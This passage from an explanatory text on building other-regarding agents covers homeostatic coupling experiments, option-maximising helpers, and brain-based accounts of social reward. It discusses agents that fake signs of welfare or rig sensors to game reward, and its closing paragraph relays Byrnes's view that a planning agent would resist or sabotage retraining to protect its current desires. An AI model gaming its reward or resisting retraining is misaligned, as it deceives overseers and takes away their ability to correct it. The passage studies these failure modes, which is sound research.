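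Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents of each kind. Uncoupled possessors rarely shared, whether or not they could see the partner's energy. Coupled possessors kept both agents alive. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, even when it wasn't needed, while those that could see it passed food more selectively. The uncoupled possessors resemble the con man, because knowing about the partner's need gave them no motive to meet it.

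These possessors received the partner's true energy level directly from the simulation. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) instead had the possessor infer it from the partner's "expression", a list of five numbers. The same fixed network turns each agent's energy into its expression. The possessor learns to infer its own energy from its own expression, then makes the same inference from the partner's. Yoshida and Man tested this in a row of five squares, where the possessor had to carry food from one end to the partner at the other.

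| What the possessor has | Average survival with a trained reader | With an untrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression only | 356 steps | 368 steps |
| Coupling only | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 steps | 1,125 steps |

The untrained reader converts expressions into random guesses about energy, yet coupled possessors that used it still kept their partners alive much longer than uncoupled ones did. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and can't yet explain it. It suggests that feeding the partner doesn't prove that the agent tracks the partner's welfare, because in this small world feeding can also be a good way to control a number that measures something else.

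None of the possessors could fake its partner's expression. Suppose we add an action that puts a permanent mask of contentment on the partner. Food lasts only about ten steps on average, so an agent that wanted only to keep its drive low would use the mask and stop delivering food. Such an agent fails all four tests. It accepts the delusion box, abandons the miner because it can't see his face, leaves no warning, and drops the teacher when her expressions stop affecting its reward.

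In this design, another individual counts as an object of concern if the agent perceives its expressions, and its welfare means having energy close to a target level. Reading those expressions correctly also depends on the agent and its partner being alike. If the partner belonged to a species that bares its teeth in fear, the agent might mistake that expression for a smile.

### Giving another more options

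An agent could also try to help without knowing what the other wants. Most goals are easier to reach with more options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) therefore trained helpers to increase the choices of another agent, the leader. The simplest measure is the number of places the leader can reach in $n$ steps. A leader that can move in four directions or stay still can reach 13 squares in two steps from the middle of an open room, but only 3 from the end of a corridor.

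Another measure also takes into account how likely the leader is to reach each place:

$$C=-\sum_s P(s)\log P(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that the leader will be in state $s$ after $n$ steps. This is the entropy of its future position. A cheaper version uses only the leader's next action and is high when several actions are about equally likely.

In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future learned to open it. In another test, the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the leader needed no help. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer options inside. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried an earlier method, in which the helper tries to increase the leader's influence over its surroundings.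 A helper using this method opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, and with that setting it also blocked the corridor.

In a harder game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. The helper was rewarded only for how much choice the leader had in its next action, not for apples. The leader still collected about as many apples as it did with a helper trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to give the leader more choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the leader's options changed at every step, while its reward signalled a problem only after it had been caught.

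The measure that takes less computation can rise when the leader becomes less decided, even if it has no more freedom. Suppose the leader has four possible moves and heads for a visible apple with probability 0.97, making each other move with probability 0.01. The entropy is about 0.24 bits. If the helper hides the apple and the leader wanders at random, the entropy rises to 2 bits, so the helper has increased the leader's measured "choice" by taking away what the leader wanted. In the games that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested, though, the measure was higher when the leader was doing well.

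Whether this agent fakes the signs when it can depends on how the designer uses the measure. If the agent wants a high reading from a sensor that estimates the leader's options, it will rig the sensor and fail the tests just as the agent with the mask does. If its utility depends on the leader's actual options, as represented in its model, it gains nothing by rigging the sensor. It then refuses the delusion box, frees the miner, who has few options, and warns the next traveller if its goal extends past its own end. It also keeps protecting the teacher's options when they no longer affect its reward.

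But options aren't the same as welfare. A patient who wants an operation has to lie still for hours, and an agent that valued only her options during those hours might keep her out of the operating theatre. The design also assumes someone has chosen whose options matter. In the game of tag, the helpers had no reason to care about the pursuers' options.

| Final goal | Refuses the fake stream | Frees the miner | Leaves the warning | Stands by the teacher |
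|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another's inferred welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward from signs of another's state | No | No | No | No |
| Another's options, inferred from a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but may not do her good |

The table assumes that the agent's model includes the people concerned, that the agent's goal covers them and the time after the agent ceases to exist, and that helping them requires little enough sacrifice. It also assumes that the agent has the final goal in the left-hand column, which isn't guaranteed for an agent that learned from reward.

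### Social rewards in the human brain

Humans also learn from rewards inside their own heads, and Byrnes has tried to explain how such learning could lead them to care about others. The brain's reward circuits have no direct access to a thought like "my friend is sad", because that thought is part of a world model each person learns from scratch. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* proposes that parts of the brain learn to predict how each thought will affect the body, such as whether it will make us tense up, laugh or cringe. Older circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can turn these predictions into reward without understanding the thought.

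In later essays, Byrnes extends this to social feelings. When I imagine a friend in pain, my brain makes some of the same predictions that it makes about my own pain. If an innate circuit can also detect that I am thinking about another person, it can penalise the thought of my friend's suffering and reward the thought of her relief. The learning process then attaches value to her relief, because that is what I was thinking about. I end up wanting her to be better, and I don't need to know about reward circuits to want this.

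Byrnes thinks almost nobody wants only reward. He himself wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who wanted only reward would accept either change, as long as the new desires brought at least as much reward.

One objection is that a circuit that responds to thoughts also rewards comfortable thoughts. A person can escape the penalty by helping her friend, but also by not reading the friend's letters or by persuading herself that the friend deserves to suffer. People do all of these things, so social rewards don't reliably produce concern, though they may still sometimes do so. Someone who has come to want her friend to be well has a reason to open the letters, since she can't help without knowing what is wrong.

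The proposed circuit is a hypothesis about the brain, and sympathy may have other explanations. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it may not apply to machines. An artificial agent has no innate social circuits unless someone builds them. An agent that could predict its rewards much better than a child can might also learn to want the reward itself.

### Where a motive comes from

The cause of a desire can differ from its object, as with the birds that feed their chicks. A man who learned to love the piano because his parents gave him sweets for practising may now play every evening with no interest in sweets. So even if Byrnes is right and a woman cares about her friend only because caring thoughts once brought her reward, a hedonist can't conclude from this that she is really after the reward.

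A motive's origin doesn't show that it is other-regarding either. A nurse who started work for the money may have come to care about her patients, or she may still want only the money. To find out, we have to see what she does when caring for them and getting paid require different actions, and what she expects to gain from it.

An agent's reward history affects how long a motive lasts. Suppose an agent has learned to value a teacher's welfare at 1, and its reward for helping her then stops. If each update moves the value halfway to the new reward of 0, the value falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon the agent no longer helps. The agent may have wanted her to be well for her own sake at the start, and lost that desire through further training. A utility function that a designer has fixed doesn't fade in this way.

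People may keep caring for longer because their social rewards continue. A friend who moves abroad can no longer do anything for me, but the thought of her being happy is still rewarding, so learning is less likely to remove my desire for her to be happy.

An agent that cared about its teacher and understood its own training might resist her attempts to retrain it, in order to protect that concern. It could foresee that after a few more rounds of learning it would stop helping her, which is bad by its present standards. Byrnes expects that a planning agent will by default sabotage the process that edits its desires, unless it has also come to want that process to continue.
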